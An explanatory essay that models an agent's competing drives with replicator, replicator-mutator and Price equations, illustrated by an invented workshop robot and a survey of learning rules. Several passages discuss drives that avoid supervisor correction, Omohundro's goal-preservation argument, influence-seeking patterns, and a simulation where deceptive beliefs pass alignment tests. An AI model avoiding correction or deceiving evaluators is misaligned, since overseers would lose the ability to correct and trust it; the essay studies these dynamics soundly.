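# Replicator and mutation-selection models of competing drives within a single agent

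## Treating an agent's drives as a population

Replicator and mutation-selection models describe how the make-up of a population changes when its members multiply at different rates and copy themselves imperfectly. Evolutionary theorists built them for genes, organisms and the strategies that animals play against one another. The same mathematics can describe a single learning agent as a population of drives, where a drive is a disposition that pushes the agent's behaviour in a particular direction when active. The models then describe how each drive's share of control over the agent's behaviour grows or shrinks.

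Take a robot that fetches parts in a workshop and learns from reward. It has three drives: one towards speed, one towards careful handling, and one towards exploring corners of the workshop that it has not visited. At the start speed has half of the control, care has 30 percent and curiosity 20 percent. Suppose careful deliveries earn the most reward, so that each update multiplies care by 1.2, leaves speed as it was, and multiplies curiosity by 0.9. The results add up to 1.04, so we divide each by 1.04 to get shares that sum to one again. Care now has about 35 percent. After ten updates it has 77 percent, and after twenty it has 96. (These numbers, like the others about this robot, are invented for illustration.)

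So far each drive has kept its aim, but learning also changes aims. Suppose that at each update there is a 5 percent chance that the care drive turns into a speed drive, perhaps because the robot learns the outward motions of careful handling but loses their purpose. Care still earns the most reward, but instead of taking over, its share levels off at 70 percent, where reinforcement adds as much as these changes remove. If the chance is 20 percent, care's share falls to zero.

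The model has three parts: each drive's share, the growth factor by which reinforcement multiplies that share, and the revision rate, which is the probability per update that a drive's aim changes.

### The evolutionary vocabulary

Variation means that the drives differ, as speed and care do. Selection means that these differences affect growth. For example, care gains control because of what it makes the robot do. Drives do not reproduce, so persistence takes the place of inheritance. The care drive after an update mostly resembles the care drive before it, and without that resemblance a gain at one update would have no bearing on the next. Mutation is a failure of this resemblance, and its counterpart in a learner is the revision of a drive.

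A drive invades when it grows from a tiny share of control. The standard test is to mix a small fraction of a new drive into an established population and see whether it outgrows the residents while it is still rare. A drive reaches fixation when it has all or nearly all of the control. Invasion does not guarantee fixation, because a drive that does well only while it is rare will spread for a while and then stop.

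### The two equations

The textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics* credits Taylor and Jonker with the first formal presentation of the replicator equation, in 1978. It reads:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − φ)

- xᵢ ("x sub i") is the share of drive i, a number between 0 and 1.
- dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes over time.
- fᵢ is the growth of drive i, which plays the part of fitness in biology. It may depend on the shares of all the other drives.
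- φ ("phi") is the average growth across all the drives, each weighted by its share.

A drive's share changes at a rate equal to the share times the amount by which the drive's growth exceeds the average. The robot example uses the step-by-step version, in which each update changes a share by xᵢ(fᵢ − φ)/φ. In the first update, speed loses about two percentage points even though its growth factor is exactly 1, because care has raised the average above 1.

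When growth rates depend on the mix of types in a population, no single type need reach fixation. *Replicator Dynamics* works through the Hawk-Dove game, in which some animals share food and others fight for it. An aggressive animal does well among sharers, but two aggressive animals that meet both get nothing. With the chapter's payoffs, a population that starts with 60 percent sharers and one that starts with 40 percent both move to an even split. Two drives in one agent could settle into a similar balance if each earned its reward mainly in situations the other created.

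The second equation adds mutation. Its usual name is the replicator-mutator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ Qⱼᵢ − xᵢ φ

Here Qⱼᵢ is the probability that drive j turns into drive i, and Σⱼ means the sum over every drive j, including drive i itself. Drive i's share rises by what all the drives pass on to it after growth and revision, and falls by its current share times the average growth. In the robot's case, Q is 0.05 for care turning into speed and 0.95 for care remaining care. If no drive ever changes its aim, each drive passes everything on to itself and the second equation reduces to the first.

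In the first equation, a drive with a share of zero stays at zero under selection, because the whole right-hand side is multiplied by xᵢ. Revision can introduce a new drive, so a model of changing motives needs the second equation.

None of this shows that an actual learner behaves this way. Whether it does depends on its learning rule. It is also doubtful that the dispositions in a trained network are distinct enough to count as a population.

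### Where the idea came from

The idea that a mind consists of many drives is older than the mathematical models. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche* describes his view of the self as an organisation of competing drives, each seeking to master the others. This view includes competition for control but little else that the models contain. Nietzsche rejected natural selection, and the article lists fixed aims among the features of a Nietzschean drive, so his account doesn't allow for drives to be revised.

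The psychologist B. F. Skinner compared learning with Darwin's natural selection. Catania (2003), in *B. F. Skinner's Science and Human Behavior*, suggests that Skinner's 1953 book may contain his earliest such comparison. The best-known statement is *Selection by consequences*, published in 1981 and reprinted in 1984 (Skinner, 1984). It distinguishes three levels at which consequences select: natural selection among organisms, reinforcement within an individual's life, and the evolution of cultures. At the second level, events that follow a response strengthen it, much as survival and reproduction favour a trait. Skinner held that this kind of selection occurs only in living things "or in machines made by living things", which allows for selection in a robot. He applied selection to responses, however, and a drive is something more general that lies behind many responses, so extending his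 account to drives is a substantive step.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed something closer to competing drives. In his account, a person contains several interests, each built around a reward, that compete for the person's behaviour. Because people overvalue rewards that are close at hand, the interest in a drink tonight can beat the interest in sobriety once the bottle is on the table. The longer-term interest can prevail only by acting early to guard against this change of mind, for instance through a promise or by keeping no drink in the house. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman made a similar proposal about the brain, in which development produces a varied stock of neuronal groups and experience strengthens the connections of some at the expense of others.

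More recent proposals concern artificial networks. *Selection processes for subagents* lists training pressures that might produce several agent-like modules inside one network. One of them is time pressure. An animal that must fight or flee, and learns only at the last moment how strong the predator is, does better if separate circuits have already worked out both plans. These are presented as rough thoughts, and the post treats even the existence of subagents in the human brain as unsettled. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats a network as a collection of subagents with their own utilities and proves that, for some collections, no choice of positive weights leaves every member strictly better off. These weights resemble the population shares in a replicator model, but the theorem concerns which weights would satisfy everyone, whereas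 a replicator model concerns the weights that reinforcement produces.

### Protection with reasoning and without it

The usual argument that an agent's goals will last comes from Omohundro (2008). In *The basic AI drives*, he argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions (rules that score outcomes by how desirable they are) from modification. He used "drive" in a different sense from the one above. On his page for the paper, he describes drives as tendencies that will be present in an AI system unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These tendencies belong to the whole agent and do not compete for shares of it.

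He argues that an intelligent system chooses actions by their expected effect on its goal. Changing its own software has unusually large effects, because it shapes everything the system does afterwards. If the change alters the goal, later versions will work towards something else, which is a bad outcome by the standard of the present goal. So the system will avoid such changes and guard against them. The transcript of his conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), describes an agent that loves books until "some mutation", or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them.

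Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored value, so that changing it is the best way to satisfy it. Storing the function might take so many resources that the agent does better by deleting unused parts. And an agent in a conflict might deter its opponent by adding a taste for retaliation and showing it to them. He thought the first two unlikely to matter much and found the third more interesting.

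*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument for reinforcement learning and looks for cases where it fails. It concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of self-modification and evaluates the future by the agent's current utility function. I think these conditions are the crux, because many learners meet neither. The workshop robot, for example, has no model of its own future updates.

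The population model can also produce the same result without foresight. Suppose a variant of the care drive happens to steer the robot away from the jobs on which a supervisor tends to correct it, though nothing in the robot represents this as a way to avoid correction. The variant's aim then changes in 1 percent of updates, compared with 5 percent for the ordinary drive. Both grow by the same factor of 1.2, but the protected variant keeps more of what it gains, so its share relative to the ordinary one rises by about 4 percent per update, or roughly sixtyfold after a hundred updates.

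This is the easy case, in which protection does not lower a drive's payoff. A drive that avoids correction may well avoid useful instruction too, and its payoff would then fall. The argument also requires that drives persist from one update to the next, that they differ in how often learning revises them, and that this difference persists. But in one way it is more troubling than Omohundro's argument. Omohundro's agent protects the goal by which it judges everything, whereas a self-protecting drive may be only one of many and can gain control by blocking corrections that would have helped the agent as a whole.

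### The nearest existing models

No published work appears to combine drives inside one learner, shares that change by a replicator rule, and a revision rate that a drive can lower. Several come close in different ways.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* comes closest to treating the drives inside a single AI system as a population. Its units are "cognitive patterns", computations within the system that affect its actions, and reinforcement learning gives them more or less influence. A pattern's influence is the degree to which it is responsible for the system's actions, which is nearly the same thing as its population share. One suggested way to measure influence is to remove the pattern and see how much the action probabilities change. The post calls a pattern an influence-seeker if it favours whichever actions will cause its own selection. Such a pattern protects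 itself with the kind of foresight that Omohundro attributes to whole agents.

The post predicts which patterns will win by tracing causes and effects through a diagram, and it has no equation for how influence changes from one update to the next. By its own account, the method will not help much if each update depends heavily on the patterns already in place. A replicator model runs update by update, so it can represent at least some of that dependence. The follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, identifies a larger omission in how the system's own reflection changes its motives. Reflection may turn out to be the dominant cause of those motives, and a bare replicator model also leaves it out.

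Equations and simulations do exist for populations of whole models. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) gives each simulated model a set of beliefs. Each belief has a true value and a separate score on an alignment test, and models with higher scores contribute more to the next generation. A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well but does harm. When test score and true value were uncorrelated, about 35 percent of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive, compared with the 25 percent expected from a random draw. When they were perfectly correlated, none were. Stronger selection made beliefs reach fixation sooner but barely changed the final population.

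In a version of Eicher's model with three clusters of beliefs, one of them deceptive, a deceptive cluster of only 10 percent led to a final population in which 32 percent of beliefs were deceptive. But the neutral cluster sits close to zero on both scales, so some of its members probably count as deceptive too, and selection may explain less of the rise than it appears. The result also bears only indirectly on drives, because reproduction here means copying an entire model and mutation swaps beliefs at a set rate, so no belief can lower its own chance of being replaced. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) does give self-preservation a role, on the ground that it lowers an AI system's chance of being shut down, but there too the competition is between systems.

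For agents that rewrite themselves, *Layered Mutability* (2026) identifies the point at which an agent's outputs become part of the data that reshapes it. Past that point, the agent may learn more and more from feedback it has selected itself, and a drive could lower its own revision rate by influencing that selection. The evidence so far is thin. In 54 self-modification experiments on six language models, *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) found that honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared among the stated values in most runs of every model and stayed there, even through more than 100 changes. This looks like a low revision rate, but the experiments measured what the models wrote about their values, not how they behaved. In the longest runs, a blind judge also could not tell the changed versions from the ones before them, so those runs are a weak test of whether a value survives revision.

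Nobody has yet established how often repeated selection for usefulness shifts an agent's safety when no attacker is involved, and the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats the question as open. Most of the evidence it reviews starts after an update has entered the agent's memory or skills, and so does not cover the step where that update was selected over other candidates.

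## How learning rules produce replicator dynamics

The workshop robot's care drive gained control in proportion to the control it already had, but only because reinforcement was assumed to multiply shares. Not all learning rules do this, so the replicator equation fits only some learners. Most of the proofs concern a learner that picks one option at a time, usually a move in a game. They carry over to drives if the learner picks which drive will control the next job, and a drive's share is the probability that it takes control. This simplifies matters, because several drives could shape the same job at once.

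### Cross's rule

The best-known proof starts from a simple reinforcement rule named after the economist John Cross. One drive takes control of a job, which earns a payoff r between 0 and 1. That drive's share then rises by ε × r × (1 − its share), where ε is a small step size. Every other drive's share falls by ε × r × its current value, so the shares still sum to one.

Suppose the robot has only two drives. Care has a share of 0.3 and earns 0.8 when it acts, speed has a share of 0.7 and earns 0.5, and ε is 0.1. If care takes the job, its share rises by 0.056. If speed takes it, care's share falls by 0.015. Care takes 30 percent of the jobs, so on average its share changes by 0.3 × 0.056 − 0.7 × 0.015, or 0.0063. The replicator equation gives the same number. The average payoff is 0.59, care earns 0.21 more than that, and 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.21 is 0.0063.

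The match holds for any number of drives:

average change in xᵢ = xᵢ · εrᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − Σⱼ xⱼ · εrⱼxᵢ = εxᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Here the sum runs over the drives other than i, and r̄ is the average payoff weighted by share. The first term contains xᵢ because a drive gains only when it acts, and the second contains it because the other drives' successes reduce drive i's share by a fraction of its current value.

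This is only the average change, and single updates vary randomly around it. If ε is a hundred times smaller and there are a hundred times as many updates, the average changes add up to the same total, while the random deviations partly cancel, so their total shrinks about tenfold. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) shows that the learning process converges to the replicator dynamics as ε approaches zero. The most important condition here, given in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), is that the result covers any fixed, finite stretch of time, with time rescaled to match the shrinking steps.

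If learning continues indefinitely, the rule can settle on speed instead of care. Speed earns less, but it still earns something, so its share rises every time it acts. With the numbers above, there is about one chance in 700 that speed takes every job from the start and care never acts. A step ten times smaller makes this chance negligible but not zero. Ianni (2011) describes a related problem with Cross's rule in games, where players may fail to learn the equilibrium action even though every other action gives them a lower payoff.

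Börgers and Sarin studied players in a game, but a single learner is closer to a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown average payouts. *Lotka-Volterra Competition Mechanism Embedded in a Decision-Making Method* (Niiyama, Furuhata and colleagues, 2019) gives such a gambler an update of the same form as Cross's and recovers the replicator equation for the average over many runs. Its simulations followed the equation closely. The paper also derives how long the best machine takes to reach 95 percent of the plays. If that machine pays 0.6 on average, the others pay 0.2 and the step size is 0.005, the formula gives about 1,500 plays with two machines and about 3,800 with a hundred. Lowering the best machine's starting share from 50 percent to 1 percent therefore makes this take only about 2.5 times as long.

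### Multiplying by payoff and multiplying by likelihood

Multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm in machine learning that also goes by the name Hedge, needs no averaging argument. At each update it multiplies every share by exp(βrᵢ) and rescales:

new xᵢ = xᵢ exp(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ exp(βrⱼ)

β ("beta") sets how strongly payoffs affect shares. This is the step-by-step replicator rule already, with exp(βrᵢ) as the growth factor. When β is small, exp(βrᵢ) is close to 1 + βrᵢ and the rule approaches the continuous equation. In the two-drive example, a β of 0.1 raises care's share by 0.0063, the same as the average under Cross's rule.

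The learner can make the same update by keeping a running total of each drive's payoffs and setting the shares in proportion to the exponentials of the totals. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014) explain in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization* that this amounts to maximising the expected total minus a penalty that keeps the shares spread out. Using the negative entropy of the shares as the penalty gives the exponential form, and with it the replicator equation.

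Multiplicative weights uses more information than Cross's rule. It needs a payoff for every drive at every update, including the drives that didn't act, so the robot would have to know what a careful delivery would have earned on a job it rushed.

Large steps can also matter when payoffs depend on what others do. Under the continuous equation, two learners playing rock-paper-scissors circle the balanced strategy at a constant distance. When Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights on this game with a step size of 0.1, the distance grew from 0.036 to 1.2 over 2,000 steps.

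Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, has the same form. Suppose the robot is unsure what its supervisor wants, and assigns probability 0.3 to care, 0.5 to speed and 0.2 to exploration. The supervisor then nods at a delivery, which she would do with probability 0.6 if she wants care, 0.5 if she wants speed and 0.45 if she wants exploration. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and divides by the total, which raises the probability of care to about 0.35. The robot's first update gave the same result because the likelihoods 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45 are in the same ratio as the growth factors 1.2, 1 and 0.9.

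If the robot lets each hypothesis control a share of its jobs equal to that hypothesis's probability, its drives follow the replicator rule exactly. But these shares grow according to how well the hypotheses fit the evidence, which may differ from how much reward they earn. For example, a hypothesis that correctly predicts the supervisor's anger gains probability from an angry response, whereas reinforcement would weaken a drive that provoked one.

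### Gradient descent, plain and squared

Most current AI systems learn by gradient descent, which nudges every adjustable number in a network in the direction that most improves performance. Suppose one such number, w, sets how strongly a drive influences behaviour, and let g be the improvement in performance per unit of extra w. Gradient descent on w gives dw/dt = g. The change doesn't depend on w, so a drive of strength 0.01 and a drive of strength 0.9 gain equally if they are equally useful. This growth is additive, and the replicator equation does not describe it. If two such numbers must sum to one, the better drive's share rises at a constant rate of Δ/2, where Δ is its advantage in payoff.

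Now suppose the network stores a different number, v, and the drive's strength is w = v²/4. Gradient descent then adjusts v.

1. A small change in v changes w by v/2 times as much. The gradient for v is therefore (v/2)g, and dv/dt = (v/2)g.
2. That movement in v passes to w through the same factor, so dw/dt = (v/2)(v/2)g = (v²/4)g = wg.

The strength w now changes in proportion to itself. Dividing each strength by the total gives shares that follow the replicator equation, with g as the growth rate. Amid and Warmuth (2020), in *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent*, derive this as one case of a general method and trace the case to Akin (1979). They also show that the replicator form is a natural gradient, meaning gradient descent with a measure of distance suited to proportions, where a move from 1 to 2 percent counts as much larger than a move from 50 to 51 percent.

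Something like this square arises whenever influence passes through two stages. For example, one number might set how strongly a fragile part activates the care drive, and another how strongly the active drive slows the robot's arm. The drive's influence is the product of the two numbers, which is a square if they are equal. Wang, Ghosal and Mazumder (2023), in *Linear programming using diagonal linear networks*, describe squared weights as loosely resembling two composed layers. This gives some reason to look for competition between circuits in trained networks, though real networks have many layers and their circuits overlap.

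The equivalence is exact only for infinitely small steps. Wang and colleagues point out that at a finite step, gradient descent multiplies v by 1 + z, while the exponential rule multiplies it by exp(z). For z = 0.2, these factors are 1.2 and 1.22, and after twenty such steps they compound to 38 and 55. Both rules still multiply v, so the qualitative picture still holds. Amid and Warmuth leave open the general question of when the step-by-step version stays close to the continuous one.

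### Why softmax learning holds back a rare drive

Language models and many other reinforcement learners choose among options using a softmax. Each option has a score, and its probability is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Multiplicative weights uses the same formula and adds each option's payoff directly to its score, while softmax policy gradient moves the scores in the direction that raises average payoff fastest. This difference substantially changes the learning dynamics.

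Take two drives, where x is the share of the better one and Δ is its advantage. Raising its score slightly raises its share by x(1 − x) times as much, and each unit of share is worth Δ. So its score rises at a rate of x(1 − x)Δ, the other drive's score falls at the same rate, and the gap between them widens at 2x(1 − x)Δ. The share responds to the gap through another factor of x(1 − x). The result is

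dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²Δ

where the replicator equation has

dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ

At equal shares the softmax learner moves half as fast as the replicator equation, and at a share of 1 percent it moves about 50 times more slowly. Under the replicator equation, the better drive takes 4.6/Δ to go from 1 percent to half of control, and 6.9/Δ if it starts from 0.1 percent. The softmax learner takes about 54/Δ from 1 percent and 506/Δ from 0.1 percent. Starting from a tenth of the share therefore makes the takeover take about 50 percent longer under the replicator equation and about nine times as long for the softmax learner.

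The reason is that a rare drive seldom acts, so a learner gets little evidence about it. This is also true under Cross's rule, but that rule changes the drive's share of control directly. If a care drive with 1 percent of control earns 0.8 and the step size is 0.1, Cross's rule raises its share to 8.9 percent at once. Softmax policy gradient changes the drive's score instead, which raises the share to only about 1.2 percent. The occasional large jumps under Cross's rule make up for how rarely the drive acts.

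Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show how this slows adaptation when circumstances change. A softmax learner plays a coin-matching game against an opponent who shows heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails afterwards. The learner can also choose a third move, which always loses. By the time the opponent switches, the learner gives tails a low probability and raises it only slowly. Its losses compared with the best fixed move grow in proportion to the length of the game, while those of multiplicative weights stay constant. A drive that training has suppressed would likewise recover slowly when it becomes useful again.

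Their remedy is to raise each score by the amount its option earned above the average, without the extra factor of the option's own probability. This restores the replicator equation. But when the learner sees only the payoff of the option it chose, the update must divide by that option's probability to stay correct on average. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this division cancels out of the ordinary softmax update but remains in the replicator version, which therefore has higher variance. For a drive with 1 percent of control, the division would make updates a hundred times larger when it acts.

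Under the replicator equation, two drives with the same payoff keep their shares in a constant ratio, but under softmax policy gradient the ratio grows in favour of the drive that starts with the larger share, for as long as a worse drive remains. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves the softmax result for a mixture of fixed behaviours with softmax weights. It also proves the more expected result that the share of every behaviour with less than the best payoff tends to zero.

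They also built such a mixture in a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They trained it to answer multiple-choice questions either as "Alice", who answers questions with label A and refuses those with label B, or as "Bob", who does the reverse. At first each name appeared in about half of the responses. After reinforcement on A-questions alone, Alice appeared in nearly all of them. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A-questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on B-questions, although the underlying questions were identical. So reinforcement can change which of a model's dispositions is in control while leaving the dispositions much as they were. But the experimenters deliberately trained both dispositions into the model, and each started with half of the control. Both equations predict the outcome, so the experiment does not show which one the model followed.

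Revision makes it harder for a rare drive to spread. Suppose a drive has an advantage of 0.2 and loses 1 percent of its share to revision in each unit of time. Under the replicator equation, it grows from any small share because 0.2 exceeds 0.01. Under softmax policy gradient, its proportional growth shrinks with its share, and below about 2.6 percent the losses exceed the growth. A new drive would have to begin above that level to spread. This is an inference from combining two equations, and an experiment on a trained network could well complicate it.

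### Forgetting as a kind of mutation

A learner that adds up payoffs forever never forgets. Sato and Crutchfield, in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, gave their learners a fading memory. Each option's score gains the payoff Rᵢ and loses a fraction α ("alpha") of its current value, and a softmax with sensitivity β turns scores into probabilities. They assumed that learning is slow compared with the interactions that produce the payoffs, so that the learner averages over many of them between changes. This gives

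dxᵢ/dt = βxᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄) + αxᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ ln(xⱼ/xᵢ)

where R̄ is the average payoff. The first term is the replicator equation. The second is the entropy term, and it comes straight from the fading scores. A high score has more to lose than a low one, so forgetting pulls all the scores together and pushes the shares towards equality.

With two drives and fixed payoffs, the ratio of their shares settles at exp(βΔ/α). If βΔ is 0.3, the better drive ends up with 95 percent of control when α is 0.1 and 73 percent when α is 0.3. The better drive always ends up with the larger share when payoffs are fixed, but an entropy term can create a threshold when payoffs depend on the shares.

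Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011), in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, compare this memory loss to mutation because it keeps a learner from settling on a single option. Garrido-Merchán interprets the entropy term the same way for Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action. He adds that the equation is exact only for a version that updates all the values together and approximate for ordinary Q-learning, which updates only the value of the action taken.

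For drives, the comparison fails in two ways. First, forgetting changes how much control each drive has but not its aim, so it never turns a care drive into a speed drive. Second, α applies to the whole learner, so no drive in this equation has its own revision rate to lower, and self-protection cannot arise. A model of self-protection needs the mutation probabilities Qⱼᵢ of the replicator-mutator equation, or at least a separate rate for each drive.

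Forgetting and mutation also affect a very rare drive differently. Suppose care has a share of 0.01 percent and speed has the rest. With α at 0.01, forgetting raises care's share by about 9 percent in one unit of time, to about 0.011 percent. If mutation instead turns 1 percent of the speed drive into care in the same time, care's share rises to about 1 percent.

### Why a share of zero never recovers

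Under every rule that leads to the replicator equation, a drive with a share of zero stays at zero, but the reason differs. Under Cross's rule, a drive with no share never acts, so it is never reinforced. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero. With squared weights, the gradient with respect to v is zero when v is zero. The entropy term cannot bring the drive back, because it also contains the factor xᵢ. Revision can bring it back. If even one update in a thousand turns a speed drive into a care drive, care returns to a share of 0.1 percent after one update, and reinforcement can then increase it.

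A softmax learner never gives an option zero probability, because that would require a score of minus infinity. But the probability can fall so low that recovery takes longer than any realistic training.

Sampling noise can also push a drive towards zero, and how far depends on the learning rule. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues studied two learners in the Hawk-Dove game who update their scores after each batch of rounds. Without memory loss, one learner ended up always aggressive and the other always peaceful, and chance decided which was which. This happened sooner with small batches, which are noisier. Chance alone can eliminate a type in a finite biological population, but they found that these learners lost an option only when the noise-free dynamics also eliminated it.

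Some learners can bring back a lost drive without revision. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm replace the entropy penalty with a quadratic one, and the shares then follow projection dynamics. An option's share can drop to exactly zero in finite time, but the learner keeps tracking its payoffs, and the option returns if they improve enough. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025) uses an equation in which any option with an above-average payoff gains share, whether or not it is in use. But the learner has to estimate payoffs from its recent experience, and it assigns a payoff of zero to any option missing from that experience. A lost drive would therefore come back only if the average payoff of the remaining drives were below zero.

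The table gives the equation for each rule with two drives, where x is the share of the better drive and Δ its advantage.

| Learning rule | Equation for x | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cross's rule | dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ | Payoffs between 0 and 1, very small steps, a fixed finite stretch of time |
| Multiplicative weights | dx/dt = βx(1 − x)Δ | Small β; a payoff for every drive at every update |
| Bayes' rule | new x = x × likelihood ÷ average likelihood | Exact at every step; growth measures fit to evidence |
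| Gradient descent on v, with w = v²/4 | dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ | Very small steps, v above zero at the start; Δ is the difference in gradients |
| Gradient descent on plain weights that sum to one | dx/dt = Δ/2 | Holds until a share reaches zero |
| Softmax policy gradient | dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²Δ | Very small steps; fixed drives |
| Softmax with fading memory | dx/dt = βx(1 − x)Δ + αx(1 − x) ln((1 − x)/x) | Learning slow compared with the interactions that produce payoffs |

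## The Price equation: separating selection from transmission

How hard an agent is to correct depends on all of its drives together. A stubborn drive can gain control while the others become easier to change, so each drive's share of control isn't enough to tell whether the whole agent has become more correctable. The Price equation splits the change in an average, such as the drives' average correctability, into a part that comes from changing shares and a part that comes from changes in the drives themselves.

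George Price published the equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. He later extended it to every kind of evolutionary change.

### Deriving the equation

Let zᵢ be the resistance of drive i to revision. It is 0 for a drive whose aim changes at the ordinary rate and 1 for a drive whose aim never changes. The protected care drive from the first section, whose aim changed in 1 percent of updates instead of 5, has a resistance of 0.8. Let wᵢ be the drive's relative growth, its growth factor divided by the average. An update turns the share xᵢ into wᵢxᵢ and may change the drive's resistance by Δzᵢ.

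1. The mean resistance before the update is Σ xᵢzᵢ. Afterwards it is Σ wᵢxᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ).
2. Subtracting the first from the second gives Δz̄ = (Σ xᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ xᵢzᵢ) + Σ xᵢwᵢΔzᵢ.
3. The average of w is 1, because w measures growth relative to the average. The bracket therefore equals E(wz) − E(w)E(z), where E means the average weighted by share. This is the definition of the covariance of w and z.
4. The last sum is the average of w times Δz.

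The result is the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance is positive when drives with above-average resistance tend to grow faster than average. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls it the selection term and the second term the transmission term. Selection is the change in average resistance that would occur if only the drives' shares changed. Transmission is the change in resistance within the drives, weighted by their new shares. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* presents the equation as a product rule, like the one for the area of a rectangle whose length and width both change.

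Nothing in the derivation depends on why a drive grows or why its resistance changes.

### A worked example

Suppose exploring now earns the most reward in the workshop. The curiosity drive also resists revision completely, because it takes the robot to corners that the supervisor never visits. She then starts visiting them and checking on careful deliveries more often, so both drives lose some of their resistance.

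| Drive | Share | Resistance | Relative growth | Change in resistance | New share | New resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Care | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| Curiosity | 0.2 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

Mean resistance starts at 0.35. If only the shares changed, it would rise to 0.40, so selection adds 0.05. Transmission contributes 0.30 × (−0.1) + 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.08. Mean resistance therefore falls to 0.32, even though the most resistant drive gained the most control.

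The selection term can also be zero when a drive protects itself. Suppose the robot has only care drives, half ordinary and half protected, with a mean resistance of 0.4, and both kinds grow at the same rate. The covariance is zero at the first update because resistance does not affect growth. Some of the care drives turn into speed drives, which have no resistance and count as descendants of the drives they came from. This removes about 1 percent of the protected share, so mean resistance falls to 0.396.

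By the second update the population includes speed drives, which grow more slowly and have no resistance, so the covariance becomes positive, at about 0.002. With the growth factors from the first section (1.2 for care and 1 for speed), mean resistance falls for three updates, rises back above 0.4 at the seventh and reaches 0.48 at the twentieth. Protection helps a drive spread because drives that keep a rewarding aim grow faster in later updates. A single update is therefore a poor guide to whether a self-protecting drive will spread.

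### Groups of drives

Drives may also compete in groups. Suppose the robot has two modules, each with its own drives, and that reinforcement affects both which module handles a job and which drive takes control within it. The selection term then splits in two:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + E(Cov_g(w, z))

W and Z are each module's mean relative growth and mean resistance, and Cov_g is the covariance inside module g. The first term is selection between modules. The second is selection within modules, averaged with each module weighted by its share. Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, credits Price with this division of selection. The same division can be repeated for groups within groups.

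Suppose two modules each have half of the control. A self-protecting drive with a resistance of 1 holds 80 percent of the first module and 20 percent of the second, and an ordinary drive with a resistance of 0 holds the rest of each. The first module earns less, perhaps because its main drive avoids useful instruction.

| Module | Growth of self-protecting drive | Growth of ordinary drive | Mean growth of module |
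|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| Second | 1.18 | 1.08 | 1.1 |

Selection within modules adds 0.016 to mean resistance, and selection between them subtracts 0.03. The self-protecting drive's share of the whole agent falls from 50 percent to 48.6 percent, although the drive outgrew its rival in both modules. Its share would have risen if the gap in growth within each module had been larger than about 0.19 instead of 0.1. Some genes create a similar conflict when they get into more than half of an animal's sperm but reduce its fertility.

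Gardner points out that there is no reason in advance to expect either level to prevail. For a learner, which level prevails depends on how strongly reinforcement acts at each.

### Frank's law, and learning without a population

Frank (2025) applies the same partition to learning algorithms in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. He starts with variants of one system, each with its own value of an adjustable number p and its own share of the population.

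The selection term is Cov(w, p). Fit the best straight line to growth against p, and call its slope f. The covariance equals f times the variance of p. When there are many such numbers, the slopes form a list f and the variances and covariances form a matrix M, so the selection term becomes Mf. The transmission term becomes b, which collects all the change that does not come from changing shares. Adding random noise ξ ("xi") with an average of zero gives

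Δp = Mf + b + ξ

Frank calls f the force, b the bias and M the metric, because M sets how far a given force moves each number. Several familiar algorithms fit this form:

- In plain gradient descent, f is the gradient of performance and M is the step size, the same for every number. There is no bias.
- In Bayesian updating, the population is the set of hypotheses, with likelihood as their growth, and M is the variance of p under the prior probabilities.
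- In Adam, an optimizer that many developers use to train neural networks, f is again the gradient. M shrinks the step for numbers whose recent gradients have been large, and b is momentum, a push in the direction of past gradients.

Momentum can account for most of an Adam step. In Frank's version of the rule, the force contributes the current gradient g, and the bias contributes um/(1 − u), where m is a running average of past gradients and u sets how slowly that average changes. If u is 0.9, g is 0.2 and m is 0.1, the force contributes 0.2 and the bias 0.9, before M scales both. Most of this step therefore comes from the bias, which takes the place of the Price equation's transmission term, even though no drive has transmitted anything.

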